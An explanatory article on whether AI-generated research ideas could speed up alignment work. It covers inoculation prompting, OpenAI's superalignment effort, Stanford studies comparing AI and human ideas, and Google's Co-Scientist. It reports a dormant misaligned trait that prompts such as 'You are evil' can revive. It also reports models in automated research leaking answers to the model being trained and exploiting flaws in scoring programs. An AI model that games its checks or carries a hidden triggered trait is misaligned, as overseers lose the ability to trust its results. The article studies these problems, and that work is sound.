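# Can AI speed up alignment research by generating ideas, and are ideas the bottleneck?

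## What it means for ideas to be the bottleneck in research

AI alignment is the field that tries to make AI systems act as their developers and users intend. Much of the work looks like ordinary machine learning, in which researchers train a language model, change something about the training, and measure how the model's behaviour changes. Language models can also propose such changes, hundreds at a time on request. For several years, some alignment researchers have hoped that AI systems could take over much of the field's work, including proposing what to try.

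Whether many more proposals would speed up alignment research depends on what the field is short of. A research idea here means a proposal specific enough to test, with a question, a method, and a criterion for success. A bottleneck is the input that would raise research output most if it increased while the others stayed fixed.

### One project, from question to next question

*Inoculation Prompting* (2025) describes a small project on how to train a model on flawed data without spreading the flaw to everything else the model does. The problem arises in fine-tuning, which is further training of a finished model on a narrow set of examples. A model fine-tuned to write insecure code can become hostile in conversations that have nothing to do with code, an effect researchers call emergent misalignment.

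The idea sounds perverse because the researchers asked for the bad trait during training, with an instruction such as "You are a malicious, evil assistant". If the instruction already accounts for the bad behaviour, training should have less effect on how the model behaves without the instruction. The researchers trained models on insecure code with the instruction in place, then tested them without it. The emergent misalignment almost never appeared when the models had no instruction or a bland one about being helpful, honest and harmless.

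The researchers then chose to check whether the trait was gone or only dormant, and found that it was dormant. Telling the model "You are evil" brought the behaviour back fairly easily, and instructions that merely mentioned writing code, whether secure or insecure, brought back some of it. The method changes what the model does by default, but a prompt can still trigger the trait. The next question is whether any training method can remove the trait, or at least reduce the number of prompts that revive it.

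### Four inputs

The idea in that project can be stated in one sentence. Turning it into a finding took labour to prepare the data, write the code and run the tests, and processor time (compute) to train the models. It also took judgement to see that an odd proposal was worth trying before there was any evidence for it, and to distrust the first good result.

Researchers call the earlier kind of judgement research taste. *Research Taste*, an entry on LessWrong, a forum where much alignment work appears, defines it as "the intuition that guides researchers towards productive lines of inquiry". More exactly, it is the ability to judge, before the work is done, which questions and methods will prove worthwhile. Taste is distinct from the ability to come up with ideas, since a person or a program can be good at one and poor at the other. The difference matters a good deal below, but it is easy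 to miss. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026), for instance, treats coming up with ideas and prioritising them as one stage of research.

There is some evidence that AI is taking over these inputs at different speeds. *ZGCM-1* (2026), which describes an open model for mathematics and search, rates how far AI had automated each part of the team's own work on a five-level scale, where level 5 means that AI also chooses the research objectives. Experimentation and monitoring reached level 4, while the design of model architectures and learning algorithms was at level 2. These ratings are one team's opinions of its own workflow, so they deserve only modest weight, but OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) gives a similar picture from a much larger organisation. By mid-August 2026, OpenAI's research staff were using 3.1 agent-workdays for every workday of human labour, while high-level planning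 made up a minimal fraction of the text its coding agents produced. That fraction is weaker evidence than it seems, because planning takes few words whoever does it. People at OpenAI still judge which ideas and results to pursue.

Zhong, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *IdeaTaste*, tried to measure the gap in taste directly. They gave six language models the research literature as it stood in 2025, collected more than 90,000 proposals, and compared them with what the same research communities published in 2026. The models reached about 26% of the human level at matching the literature cited and 18% at matching the ideas. They fairly often picked the tasks and methods that researchers went on to use, but mostly missed the concrete approaches. The benchmark scores proposals by how closely they resemble what human researchers did next, so it tests whether models share human taste, not whether that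 taste is good, and a model with a better idea than anyone in the field would score badly.

### A simple model of research output

A rough formula keeps the inputs apart:

useful results = ideas tested × share that work × share of working results correctly recognised

Labour and compute cap the first term. A group can test no more ideas than its people have hours for, and no more than its processors can run, and whichever limit is lower decides. (Economists who model AI research allow labour and compute to replace each other to some degree; a hard cap is the simplest case.)

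Suppose a group can test 20 ideas a year, 1 in 10 works, and the group recognises half of those that work. That gives 20 × 0.1 × 0.5 = 1 useful result a year. These numbers are illustrative and don't come from a study. The table changes one thing at a time.

| Change | Ideas tested | Share that work | Share recognised | Useful results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 20 | 10% | 50% | 1 |
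| Ten times as many proposals, picked at random | 20 | 10% | 50% | 1 |
| Success rate doubles | 20 | 20% | 50% | 2 |
| Group recognises every working result | 20 | 10% | 100% | 2 |
| Labour and compute both double | 40 | 10% | 50% | 2 |
| Ten times as many proposals, picked with some taste | 20 | 18% | 50% | 1.8 |

More proposals alone don't increase the output, because the group was already testing as many as it could. Better proposals double it, but so does better checking, and so does doubling both labour and compute. The formula by itself therefore doesn't show which input is the bottleneck. That depends on how much each input can still increase and what that would cost. Recognition can at most double, while the success rate could in principle rise tenfold.

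The last row shows when a large supply of ideas starts to help. Suppose the group has 200 proposals, of which 20 would work, and a reader with only a little taste, who is twice as likely to pick any given good proposal as any given bad one. If the reader picks 20, between three and four will work on average, compared with two if the picks were random. A surplus of ideas helps in proportion to how well somebody can choose among them, and doesn't help if they can do no better than chance.

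The formula omits failed ideas that the group mistakes for successes, which can do more harm than a missed discovery if others build on them. It also treats ideas as independent, but twenty variants of one approach may produce two working experiments that amount to a single finding. This is why some researchers measure idea diversity, the number of different approaches that a set of ideas covers.

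### Two meanings of "faster ideas"

When people say AI will speed up ideation, they may mean that it saves time or that it improves the ideas, and the maximum gains from the two are very different.

The share of research time spent coming up with ideas limits how much AI can speed up research by generating them. If a project takes 100 days and its researchers spend 10 of them working out what to do, an AI system that makes this step instant cuts the project to 90 days. That is a 1.11-fold speed-up, the most that speeding up this step can achieve. In general, removing a share *f* of the work multiplies the pace by 1/(1 − *f*). Jan Leike, who co-led OpenAI's alignment effort at the time, relied on this arithmetic in the podcast interview *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (Filan, 2023) when he said that one would want to automate 99% or 99.9% of the tasks in alignment research. This would allow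 a speed-up of at most 100 or 1,000 times, respectively.

Speeding up ideation makes a bigger proportional difference when other work is faster. Suppose a project takes 10 days of thinking and 90 days of other work. If AI makes the other work ten times faster, the project takes 19 days, and thinking takes up more than half of them. Making ideation instant would then more than double the pace. OpenAI expects a similar shift in its own laboratories, where the tasks that are hardest to automate should take up a growing share of researchers' effort and become the bottlenecks, with compute as a further limit.

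Better ideas help by raising the share of projects that succeed, however little time it takes to come up with them. A decision made in an afternoon can settle what ten people do for six months. In January 2026 Leike, by then at Anthropic, wrote in *Alignment is not solved* that decisions based on taste take up "only a very small fraction" of the time his team spends on alignment research, so automating the engineering alone would let the team get much more done. His claim about time is plausible, and he was well placed to know. But the time spent on those few decisions doesn't show how much more the team would find if they were better.

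Leike suggested that if models never acquire taste, we could let them try many things, including ones that a person with taste would skip, and filter the findings afterwards. In the formula, more tests would compensate for a lower success rate. This approach needs a lot of compute and requires judgement after the experiments rather than before them.

### Where the hope came from

The best-known early version of the plan is also Leike's. On 29 March 2022 Leike, in *Musings on the Alignment Problem*, his blog, proposed "a minimal viable product for alignment", borrowing the start-up term for the simplest version of a product that is already useful. People would not have to solve alignment for all future systems. They would have to build one AI system, aligned well enough to trust with the work, that speeds up alignment research, and that system would help to align the next. (Carlsmith, in *Can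 we safely automate alignment research?*, later put the bar for such an "alignment MVP" at safe work on a level with top human experts.)

Two of Leike's arguments concern ideas, and they support somewhat different conclusions. He argued that judging an alignment idea is often easier than having it, and asked what the best of 100 ideas from a future language model would look like, or the best of a million. This is an extreme version of the last row of the table. He also argued that the field was short of people, since it already had many more promising ideas and projects than researchers to pursue them. If so, automation would help first by supplying labour, and a million more ideas would only add to the backlog.

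Readers criticised the first argument in the LessWrong discussion of *A minimal viable product for alignment*. One reply defended it by arguing that if people can't evaluate alignment proposals, the field is in trouble anyway, since nobody could recognise a good human proposal either. A decent answer in the same thread was that people may be reasonably good at judging proposals from humans who are trying to solve the problem, but much worse at judging proposals from a very capable model optimising for the highest score from its judges.

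OpenAI made the plan a company programme in July 2023, when *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) announced a team under Leike and Ilya Sutskever, the company's chief scientist, to build "a roughly human-level automated alignment researcher" and then run it at great scale. The company gave itself four years to solve the core technical problems and promised the effort 20% of the compute it had secured by then.

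In the 2023 interview with Filan, Leike divided the work to be automated into two kinds. The first was the engineering work of implementing experiments, running them and looking at the results. He expected general progress in machine learning to automate this. The second was deciding questions such as which experiments to run. He thought automating those decisions was the alignment team's real job, because experts disagreed so much about what to do next. Filan objected that even a small task like suggesting the next experiment requires a view of the whole problem. Leike replied that a human could judge each suggestion by asking whether it looked better than what they would have thought of.

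OpenAI's team for automating alignment research lasted less than a year. In May 2024 both its leaders left, and OpenAI disbanded the group of about 25 people and reassigned them. *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024, Fortune) reports that the team never got anything close to the promised share, according to half a dozen people familiar with its work, and that managers routinely turned down its requests for extra processors. The team did publish experiments in which a weaker model supervised a stronger one, but one source said that the lack of compute held back its more ambitious ideas. Leike, one of the team's leaders, wrote publicly that it had at times been "struggling for compute". The other sources were anonymous and OpenAI did not respond to Fortune, so the details are uncertain. On this account, the first large attempt to automate alignment research had ideas that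 it lacked the compute to test.

OpenAI kept this goal after the team ended. In September 2026 it said that it had an automated "research intern", able to do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, and that it was aiming for an automated AI researcher by March 2028 that could also work on alignment. Leike reported in *Alignment is not solved* that Claude models since Claude 3.7 Sonnet had been passing the brainstorming interview that his team at Anthropic gives to job candidates. Passing such an interview shows that a model can produce ideas that sound right to experts, but nobody runs the experiments to see whether the ideas work.

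### How an automated researcher works

An agent is a language model that works in a loop with tools, so it can search the literature, write code, start a training run, read the result and continue from there. A benchmark is a fixed set of test items with a scoring rule. Post-training is the training developers give a model, after it has learned from a large body of text, to shape how it behaves.

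*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) describes agents called automated alignment researchers, or AARs. Each AAR took on a failure such as deception, proposed a post-training method to counter it, trained a model for about half an hour, checked the score on safety benchmarks, and tried again. Improving a method step by step against a measured score is called hill-climbing. Hill-climbing can produce a method that improves only on the benchmark, so a careful experimenter also runs a held-out test, on data or tasks kept from the researcher, to see whether the gain is real.

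All of this assumes an outcome-gradable problem, meaning one where a program can score success automatically. Cotton-Barratt (2026), in *Three types of automated alignment work*, points out that designing the measure is often the hardest part of empirical alignment research, and he groups it with conceptual work, where there is little reliable signal of progress. When an agent starts improving its score on a benchmark, a person has already had one of the difficult ideas, which is how to measure success.

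Chen and colleagues write that progress on failures of this kind is "bottlenecked by human researcher time", by which they mean the slow loop of proposing a method, running it and checking that the fix holds up. That one phrase covers ideas, labour and judgement together. Figures from the AI companies won't separate them either: Sarma, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive Self-Improvement and Automated AI Research and Development*, a paper from the research institute RAND, found no systematic reporting on how far improvements in models trace back to ideas that AI generated. The evidence has to come from individual experiments, systems and estimates, and there are three things to ask of them:

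1. When somebody actually tests AI-written ideas, do they work as often as the ideas of human researchers, or more often?
2. Is a shortage of good ideas what holds research back, or is it labour, compute or judgement?
3. Does this kind of help speed up safety research more than it speeds up research that makes AI more capable?

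## The Stanford studies of AI-written research ideas

Testing whether AI-written ideas work as often as human ones requires people to carry out both kinds without knowing which is which. In 2024, three Stanford researchers, Chenglei Si, Diyi Yang and Tatsunori Hashimoto, had experts compare written ideas of both kinds, and the experts rated the AI ideas higher. In 2025, the three reported that the AI ideas lost this lead after other researchers carried out some of the ideas from both groups.

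Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from June 2024, generated all the AI ideas, so the results are out of date as a measure of what models can do. They are still good evidence about how well experts can tell from a written proposal whether an idea will work.

### Comparing ideas on paper

For *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?*, Si, Yang and Hashimoto (2024) recruited 104 researchers in natural language processing, the branch of AI that deals with human language. Of the 104, 49 wrote one idea each, 79 reviewed ideas, and some did both. All the ideas were about prompting, which means improving a language model's behaviour by changing its instructions, because such projects need little computing hardware. The seven topics were bias, coding, safety, multilingual work, factual accuracy, mathematics and uncertainty. Five of the 49 writers chose safety.

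The researchers tried to remove obvious differences between the human and AI ideas that might sway reviewers but had nothing to do with quality. Each writer picked a topic, and the AI system produced an idea on the same topic. Every proposal followed the same template, which ran from a problem statement to a step-by-step experiment plan and a fallback plan. A language model then rewrote all the proposals in one style, and Si checked that the human ideas had kept their content. In a small trial, experts who tried to tell the rewritten AI ideas from the human ones were right half the time, no better than guessing.

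The AI system was simple. For each topic, Claude collected up to 120 papers from a database, ranked them and then wrote 4,000 rough ideas. Each prompt contained ten of the papers, six worked examples and the titles of Claude's earlier ideas, with a request not to repeat them.

The model repeated earlier ideas anyway. To find duplicates, the researchers turned each idea into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents a text's meaning. They discarded any idea whose embedding scored above 0.8 for similarity to an earlier one, on a scale where 1 means identical. About 200 of the 4,000 ideas, or 5%, remained. The share of new ideas shrank with each batch, so another 4,000 would have added very few new ones.

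Claude then ranked the remaining ideas by comparing them in pairs over five rounds, as in a Swiss-system chess tournament, where players meet opponents with similar records. The researchers had tried this method on 1,200 submissions to ICLR, a machine learning conference. Claude picked the accepted paper 71.4% of the time when shown one accepted and one rejected paper.

Reviewers scored three sets of 49 ideas, which were ideas from human experts, the AI ideas that Claude ranked highest, and AI ideas that Si picked by hand from the same pool. Only 17 of Si's picks were also among Claude's. Across 298 blind reviews, on a scale of 1 to 10, the human ideas averaged 4.84 for novelty, Claude's top-ranked ideas 5.64 and Si's picks 5.81. The difference in novelty between the AI and human ideas was statistically significant whether the researchers counted each review, each idea or each reviewer as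 one data point.

Claude's top-ranked ideas scored clearly higher than the human researchers' ideas only on novelty. They scored slightly lower on feasibility (6.34 against 6.61) and slightly higher overall (4.85 against 4.68), but both differences could easily be due to chance. The reviewers' overall scores closely tracked their scores for excitement and novelty, and had almost no relation to their scores for feasibility.

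The human ideas were probably not the writers' best. Of the 49 writers, 37 came up with their idea for the study, within a ten-day limit, and on average the writers ranked their idea at about the top 43% of their own past ideas. So the study compared the best few of some 200 AI ideas per topic with a middling idea from each human. This is a lopsided comparison of ability, but it is a reasonable test of the hope described earlier, because AI can produce many ideas with little effort, which can then be filtered.

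The low agreement among reviewers is more worrying, because experts who disagree so much can't all be good at predicting which ideas will work. Si and colleagues split each idea's reviewers into two halves and checked whether the halves agreed on which ideas belonged in the top quarter and which in the bottom. The halves agreed 56.1% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. By the same measure, reviewers of finished papers at ICLR agreed 71.9% of the time.

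### Carrying the ideas out

For the second stage, described in *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) signed up 66 researchers. Participants named their preferred topics, and the organisers assigned each person a random idea within those topics so that nobody could choose the ideas that looked best. The 43 who finished completed 24 projects based on AI ideas and 19 based on human ideas. Only one person dropped out because the idea was too vague to carry out, and the others left for personal reasons.

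Participants had three months and spent 103 hours on average. They could change experimental details, such as which datasets to use, but not the proposed method. Each wrote a four-page paper and handed in the code. Then 58 reviewers, who did not know where the ideas came from, wrote 181 reviews. The table gives the average scores for the same ideas before and after participants carried them out.

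| Score (1 to 10) | AI ideas on paper | AI ideas carried out | Human ideas on paper | Human ideas carried out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 5.78 | 4.73 | 4.91 | 4.90 |
| Excitement | 5.65 | 3.90 | 4.40 | 4.48 |
| Effectiveness | 6.00 | 4.13 | 4.83 | 4.78 |
| Overall | 5.38 | 3.41 | 4.60 | 3.97 |

Reviewers scored effectiveness by how well they expected an idea to work before the experiments, and by how well it had worked afterwards. The AI ideas' effectiveness scores fell by almost two points, while the human ideas' scores hardly changed. Scores fell more for the AI ideas than for the human ideas on all four measures. These differences are statistically significant even with only 43 projects, because each idea is compared with its own earlier score.

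After execution, the human ideas had higher averages on every measure, but this doesn't show that human ideas are better. None of the differences in final scores was significant when the researchers counted each idea as one data point. Some were significant when they counted every review separately, but four or five reviews of one paper are not independent evidence about whether humans or AI produce better ideas. Si and colleagues had preregistered the hypothesis that the final scores would differ, and they concluded that they had too few projects to confirm it.

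Chance in the selection of ideas may also explain part of the fall. The 24 AI ideas in the execution study had an average effectiveness rating of 6.00 before execution, compared with about 5.5 for all AI ideas in the 2024 study. The 19 human ideas averaged 4.83, compared with 5.1 for the full human set. If those differences were noise in the ratings, the AI ideas would have tended to fall and the human ideas to rise, whatever their quality. Using the full-set averages instead cuts the difference between the AI and human falls from 1.83 points to roughly 1.1. This rough adjustment suggests that the effect is real but smaller than the unadjusted difference.

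Poor execution is a less likely explanation. Participants spent fewer hours on the AI ideas than on the human ones, 94 against 113 on average, but reviewers rated the code equally good and found that both sets of projects followed the original proposals about equally closely.

These results don't fit directly into the formula for research output, because an effectiveness score of 4.13 out of 10 is a reviewer's opinion of a finished experiment, not the share of ideas that work. The results do suggest that Claude 3.5 Sonnet's best ideas, once tried, were no better than ordinary ideas from human experts and may have been worse.

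### Why the ratings fell

One cause of the larger drop in the AI ideas' scores was that some of the experiments they proposed were too expensive to run. The proposal for "Sociolinguistic Role-Play Prompting" included a study in which native speakers and cultural experts would judge a model's answers, which reviewers liked. The person who carried it out replaced the human judges with a language model to save time and money, and a later reviewer counted this as a weakness. The same kind of replacement was made in six of the AI ideas and none of the human ones. But when Si and colleagues excluded those six, the AI ideas' scores still fell significantly more than the human ideas' scores, so this explains only a little of the gap.

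The bigger change was in what reviewers looked at. Reviewers of the proposals had no results to judge, and several wrote that the idea would be exciting if it worked. When the projects were carried out, many methods did not beat simple alternatives. "Empathetic Cascading Networks", for example, showed no marked improvement over a basic prompt that asked for empathy. Reviewers of the finished projects also noticed missing comparisons, poor choices of metric and high running costs, which almost nobody had raised about the proposals.

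This explains why scores fall in general, and human ideas did lose 0.6 points overall, but it doesn't explain why AI ideas fell so much further. One possible reason is that when a program picks the top few ideas from 200, it tends to pick those that look better than they are. But Claude's rankings agreed with the human reviewers only slightly more often than chance, so its filter can't have strongly favoured the ideas they liked. Another possibility is that the human writers had run similar experiments before and avoided ideas they knew would disappoint. That would be research taste in the sense used here, though neither study tested this explanation.

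For most measures, an idea's score on paper was only weakly correlated with its score after execution. Among the AI ideas, the correlation for excitement was moderately negative, so the ideas that reviewers found most exciting on paper tended to score lower on excitement after execution. The 24 projects are too few to put much weight on that negative correlation, but the data also give no evidence of the strong positive correlation that would be needed to filter ideas well by their scores on paper.

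Li and Chen (2026), in *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories*, found a similar problem in a small blind study of 26 pairs, each containing an idea that researchers had carried out and an untested rewrite of it. A judge who saw only the text preferred the rewrite in ten pairs, and access to the literature did not prevent this. An untested version can claim anything without the compromises that experiments usually force on an idea.

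Li and Chen also point out that the idea in a published paper is rarely the one the project started with, because researchers revise it as results come in. The Stanford participants weren't allowed to do that. The rule applied equally to both groups and was necessary for a clean comparison, but it meant the study tested ideas only in their original form. An AI idea that fails as written may still lead a good researcher to something better.

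Here, experts with plenty of relevant experience spent about half an hour on each proposal and still could not judge the ideas reliably. This bears on Leike's argument that judging an alignment idea is often easier than having one. Judging may still be easier, but if careful reading by experts gives so little information, researchers have to run experiments to find out which ideas are good, which takes labour and compute.

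Only six of the 43 projects were about safety, four based on AI ideas and two on human ideas. Si and colleagues published eight randomly chosen projects, three of them on safety. The two based on AI ideas proposed prompts to help a model resist attempts to make it misbehave. They scored 4.8 and 4.5 overall, well above the AI average of 3.41, while the human safety project scored 5.3. Three projects are too few to show that AI is better at safety ideas than at others, but nothing here suggests that it is worse.

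### Many ideas, or many different ideas?

Only about 200 of Claude's 4,000 ideas per topic were distinct, and even those may have had a lot in common. Tang and Yang (2026) measured this kind of overlap across science as a whole in *AI Research Agents Narrow Scientific Exploration*. They collected groups of five related papers from 155 research areas in 12 fields, gave each group to AI systems as a starting point, and asked for new ideas. They combined five language models with five ways of organising the work, from a single prompt to teams of agents that debate and rank proposals. This produced 219,655 usable ideas.

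The AI ideas were more alike than human papers from the same area. The average embedding distance between two ideas was 0.554 for AI and 0.599 for humans. This 7.5% difference is modest, but it held in 11 of the 12 fields, all except mathematics. Using several models didn't help much, since ideas from two different models were still closer together (0.570) than human papers were. GPT-5.4, the only proprietary model in the study, produced the least varied ideas.

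Tang and Yang also asked whether the AI ideas anticipated where research went next. For each field, they listed the 10% of keywords that human papers used most often in the following year. The AI ideas included 28.5% of these keywords, while later human papers that cited the starting papers included 36.5%.

This test probably doesn't measure the value of the ideas. The keywords are the most common ones, so proposals on popular topics score higher. A good idea that nobody else was pursuing would score nothing, while a vague proposal full of fashionable terms would do well. The human papers were also written later, when it was easier to see where the field was heading. The results for individual models look odd too, since few people would choose Llama 3.1 8B over GPT-5.4 as a source of research ideas. Llama 3.1 8B, the smallest of the four open models, covered 36.3% of the keywords, and GPT-5.4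 only 7.3%. These figures aren't directly comparable, however, because the human papers in the GPT-5.4 comparison covered just 14.2%.

A second metric comes closer to measuring an idea's value, but it is weak. Tang and Yang estimated each AI idea's likely impact from the citations of the 20 human papers most similar to it. The AI ideas scored 0.387 and the later human papers 0.492, though GPT-5.4's ideas scored about the same as the human papers. When they tested the method on human papers, its estimates had a correlation of only 0.155 with the citations those papers received.

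The most useful result for alignment may be that only 10.5% of the AI ideas included a research question that was missing from the starting papers, while 90.4% proposed a new method, according to labels assigned by a language model. The shortage of new questions would matter little for alignment research that needs more ways to attack known problems, but it would make the ideas much less helpful for research that is still working out what the problems are.

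Chen, Zhao and Cohan (2026), in *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas*, compared the ideas in 11,683 published papers with ideas from nine models. For each paper, they worked out which earlier papers had probably inspired it and asked the models for a new idea based on those earlier papers. They then sorted the human and AI ideas into seven kinds of motivation and seven kinds of method. Depending on the model, 47% to 64% of the AI ideas were about connecting separate lines of work, compared with 12.1% of the human ideas.

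To measure idea diversity, they used normalised Shannon entropy. If *p*ᵢ is the share of ideas in category *i*, and there are *k* categories, then

*H* = −(Σ *p*ᵢ log *p*ᵢ) / log *k*

This measure is 1 when the ideas are spread evenly over the categories and 0 when they all fall into one. For motivations, the human ideas scored 0.926 and the models' ideas scored between 0.550 and 0.758. The gap was smaller for methods, where the human ideas scored 0.920 and the models' ideas between 0.723 and 0.879.

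The set-up exaggerates the difference somewhat. The prompt asked models to find gaps across several papers, which encourages them to connect those papers. The human ideas also came from thousands of research groups, while each set of AI ideas came from a single model, and one research group's ideas might look narrow as well. Even so, asking one model for a hundred ideas is something like asking a single researcher with strong habits. The individual ideas can still be respectable. A language model graded those from Claude Sonnet 4.6 about as highly as the human ones on whether they identified a precise problem.

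### Newer models and ideas tested by machine

*Ideation Arena* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) is the closest thing to a repeat of the 2024 study with newer models. In it, 105 computer scientists made more than 6,000 blind comparisons between ideas from 14 models and several research agents. GPT-5.1 came first, with Claude 4.5 Opus close behind. One agent design raised DeepSeek V3.2 from seventh place to second, but four others made it do worse than it did without an agent. The study included no human ideas and nobody ran any experiments, so the ranking reflects only which AI proposals experts like. When two experts judged the same pair, they agreed 56.8% of the time, about as poorly as in 2024, although the two studies measured agreement differently.

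Another approach is to train models to have ideas. *IdeaScientist* (Liu, Tao and colleagues, 2026) divides the job among three agents. The first looks for a weakness that existing solutions share, the second searches other fields for a mechanism that solved a similar problem, and the third writes the proposal. The agents draw on a library of 2.77 million ideas from published papers. Each agent's training reward depended partly on how closely its output matched what human researchers went on to publish in 2026.

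On a combined score for novelty and quality, the system reached 74.6, compared with 68.7 for Claude Opus 4.8 and 69.5 for GPT-5.4 running in their makers' own agent software. Its whole advantage came from novelty, since it scored 80.4 on quality, below Claude's 85.5 and GPT-5.4's 84.4. A language model gave all these scores, and two human experts who rated 50 of the proposals agreed with each other only moderately. Nobody carried out the ideas. The first Stanford study left the evidence in roughly the same state, with AI ideas ahead on novelty and no evidence about whether they work.

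Si, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research*, instead had machines test every idea. They chose two problems that could be scored automatically: training a small language model to a fixed standard as quickly as possible, and improving a method for teaching a small model mathematics. A model proposed a batch of 50 or 80 ideas and wrote the code for them, and a cluster of processors ran the experiments and returned the scores. In the next round, the model combined features of the ideas that had beaten the baseline and proposed some new ones. This continued for ten rounds.

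The average idea made performance worse. On the mathematics problem, the starting method reached 48.0% accuracy, while ideas that changed the algorithm averaged between 44.5% and 46.5%, depending on the model. But the best idea, from Claude 4.5 Sonnet, simplified the standard algorithm, then tuned its settings, and reached 69.4%. The best student in a Stanford graduate course with the same assignment reached 68.8%. On the other problem, the best idea cut training time from 35.9 minutes to 19.7, while human experts competing on a public leaderboard had cut it to 2.1 minutes.

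So a low success rate matters much less when testing is automatic, and Leike's suggestion to try many things and filter afterwards looks sensible there. But the requirements are demanding, because the problem has to be outcome-gradable and the score has to be hard to cheat. During early development, some of the models' changes gave the model in training access to words it was supposed to predict, and the researchers had to block this. They also didn't check whether the winning ideas worked on other data or at a larger scale, so some of the gain may not carry over.

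The same study shows that a good idea can look bad if the model coding it implements it poorly. On the mathematics problem, 84% of Claude 4.5 Sonnet's ideas ran successfully when Claude wrote the code, but only 42% did when GPT-5 wrote it.

Si and colleagues then tried to train a model to generate better ideas by rewarding it for good experimental results. The average result improved, but the best result in each round did not, because the model learned to favor safe ideas. Variations on two simple changes made up 51 of the 128 ideas in a batch at the start of training and 119 by the end. In research, one idea that greatly improves on existing methods is worth more than a hundred that help slightly, so this kind of training can raise the average result and still slow down discovery.

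They describe automated AI research as bottlenecked by language models' ability to generate effective ideas. *The Ideation Bottleneck* (2026) makes a similar claim about economics. It found that AI-generated research trailed human research by 2.23 standard deviations in the quality of ideas and by 0.90 in execution. Both claims are about what limits AI systems that do research from start to finish, so they don't show that human researchers are short of ideas. If anything, they suggest that AI is more useful as a source of labour than of ideas, since it comes closer to human standards in execution.

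In *AIM*, Google researchers Choi, Dalvi Mishra and colleagues (2026) argue that in automated research, getting reliable evidence about an idea takes far more resources than proposing one. Their system groups related ideas into clusters, estimates which clusters are promising, and divides a fixed number of experiments between them. A separate agent checks that the code implements the idea and doesn't exploit flaws in the scoring program, because otherwise the system would draw the wrong conclusion from the result. On two groups of automatically scored engineering tasks, ten in total, the system beat the best existing one by 1.6 and 4.9 percentage points.

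They also conclude from their mathematical analysis that a wide range of ideas matters most when a problem has many plausible approaches but only a few good ones. When most plausible approaches work reasonably well, it is better to pick one and refine it.

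## Google's AI co-scientist and hypotheses tested in the laboratory

Reviewers judged whether ideas had worked in the Stanford studies, but in biology a laboratory can test an AI-written hypothesis on living cells. The best-documented example is Co-Scientist, a system that Google built on its Gemini language models to propose hypotheses to scientists. Google released a first account in February 2025. *Accelerating scientific discovery with Co-Scientist* (Gottweis, Weng and colleagues, 2026), the later version published in Nature, reports tests on leukaemia, liver scarring and the spread of genes between bacteria. The system ran on Gemini 2.0, which is now an old model.

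### How the system produces a hypothesis

A scientist describes a research goal in ordinary language. The description can be a single sentence or come with hundreds of papers, and it can include constraints such as the techniques available in the laboratory. The system turns this into criteria for judging hypotheses, which by default should fit the goal and be plausible, new, testable and safe. It divides the work among six agents, each of them Gemini with different instructions, and a supervising agent selects which one runs next.

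1. The first agent searches the literature and writes some initial hypotheses. It may also simulate a debate between experts, or look for assumptions that would lead to a discovery if they proved true.
2. The second reviews the hypotheses. A quick check without web access removes the obviously flawed ones, and a fuller review searches for papers that contradict or anticipate the rest. The deepest review splits a hypothesis into separate assumptions and checks each one, to see whether an error is fatal or easy to repair.
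3. The third runs a tournament in which hypotheses meet in pairs. It simulates a debate of several turns between top-ranked hypotheses before picking a winner, and makes a single quick comparison for the others.
4. The fourth measures how similar the hypotheses are, which helps to remove duplicates and to match close rivals in the tournament.
5. The fifth revises the leading hypotheses by filling gaps from the literature, merging several into one, or simplifying them so that they are easier to test.
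6. The sixth looks for criticisms that keep recurring and adds them to the other agents' instructions for the next round. Nobody retrains the underlying model.

The tournament uses Elo ratings, which come from chess. In the standard version, a hypothesis rated *A* should beat one rated *B* with probability 1 / (1 + 10^((*B* − *A*)/400)). A win raises the winner's rating, and raises it more if the win was less likely. Every hypothesis starts at 1,200, so one rated 1,400 should beat a new one about 76% of the time.

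Across 203 research goals, the ratings of the best hypotheses rose the longer the system ran. But Gemini also judges the matches that determine these ratings, and the lessons from those matches go back to the agents that write the next hypotheses. Some of the rise could therefore come from hypotheses that score better with Gemini without being any more likely to be true.

Human experts only slightly preferred Co-Scientist to three ordinary models. They ranked the four systems' outputs for 11 biomedical problems from 1 (best) to 4. Co-Scientist had the best average rank, 2.36, but four equally good systems would each have averaged 2.5. Gottweis and colleagues say the comparison was too small for reliable conclusions.

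Scientists can add ideas, review hypotheses or change the goal at any point. Scientists also did all the laboratory work, and for the drug experiments they chose which hypotheses to test.

| Problem | What the system proposed | Who chose what to test | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leukaemia, approved drugs | 30 top-ranked drugs | Oncologists chose 5 | 3 worked against leukaemia cells |
| Leukaemia, drugs with no earlier evidence | A ranked list | Experts chose 3 | 1 worked against leukaemia cells |
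| Liver scarring | 3 targets for drugs | Experts chose the top-ranked hypotheses | Drugs against 2 targets reduced scarring in lab-grown tissue |
| Bacterial gene transfer | 5 ranked explanations | Nobody, since the experiments already existed | The first matched an unpublished finding |

### Leukaemia drugs

Acute myeloid leukaemia is an aggressive blood cancer with few good treatments for patients who relapse. The system had to choose from a list of 2,300 approved drugs those that might be repurposed to treat it. Oncologists picked five of its suggestions based on how each drug might act on the disease. Binimetinib, pacritinib and cerivastatin reduced the survival of leukaemia cells, while pravastatin and dimethyl fumarate did not.

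The successful drugs already had some evidence behind them. The most striking was binimetinib, a melanoma drug, which had an effect at concentrations as low as 2 nanomolar. But an earlier clinical trial had found that binimetinib alone did little for leukaemia patients who had relapsed after many treatments. Co-Scientist proposed something different, giving it to newly diagnosed patients, but an experiment on cell lines can't show whether that would help them.

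In a stricter test, the researchers asked for drugs that nobody had tried against this leukaemia, even in the laboratory. Experts picked three, and only one, KIRA6, had much effect. In one leukaemia cell line, KIRA6 halved cell growth at 10 nanomolar, compared with 180 for a non-cancerous control line. Gottweis and colleagues emphasise this 18-fold difference, but the other three leukaemia lines required 144, 870 and 1,750 nanomolar. Two of the four leukaemia lines therefore needed much higher concentrations than the control cells, so KIRA6 may suit one subtype of the disease at best.

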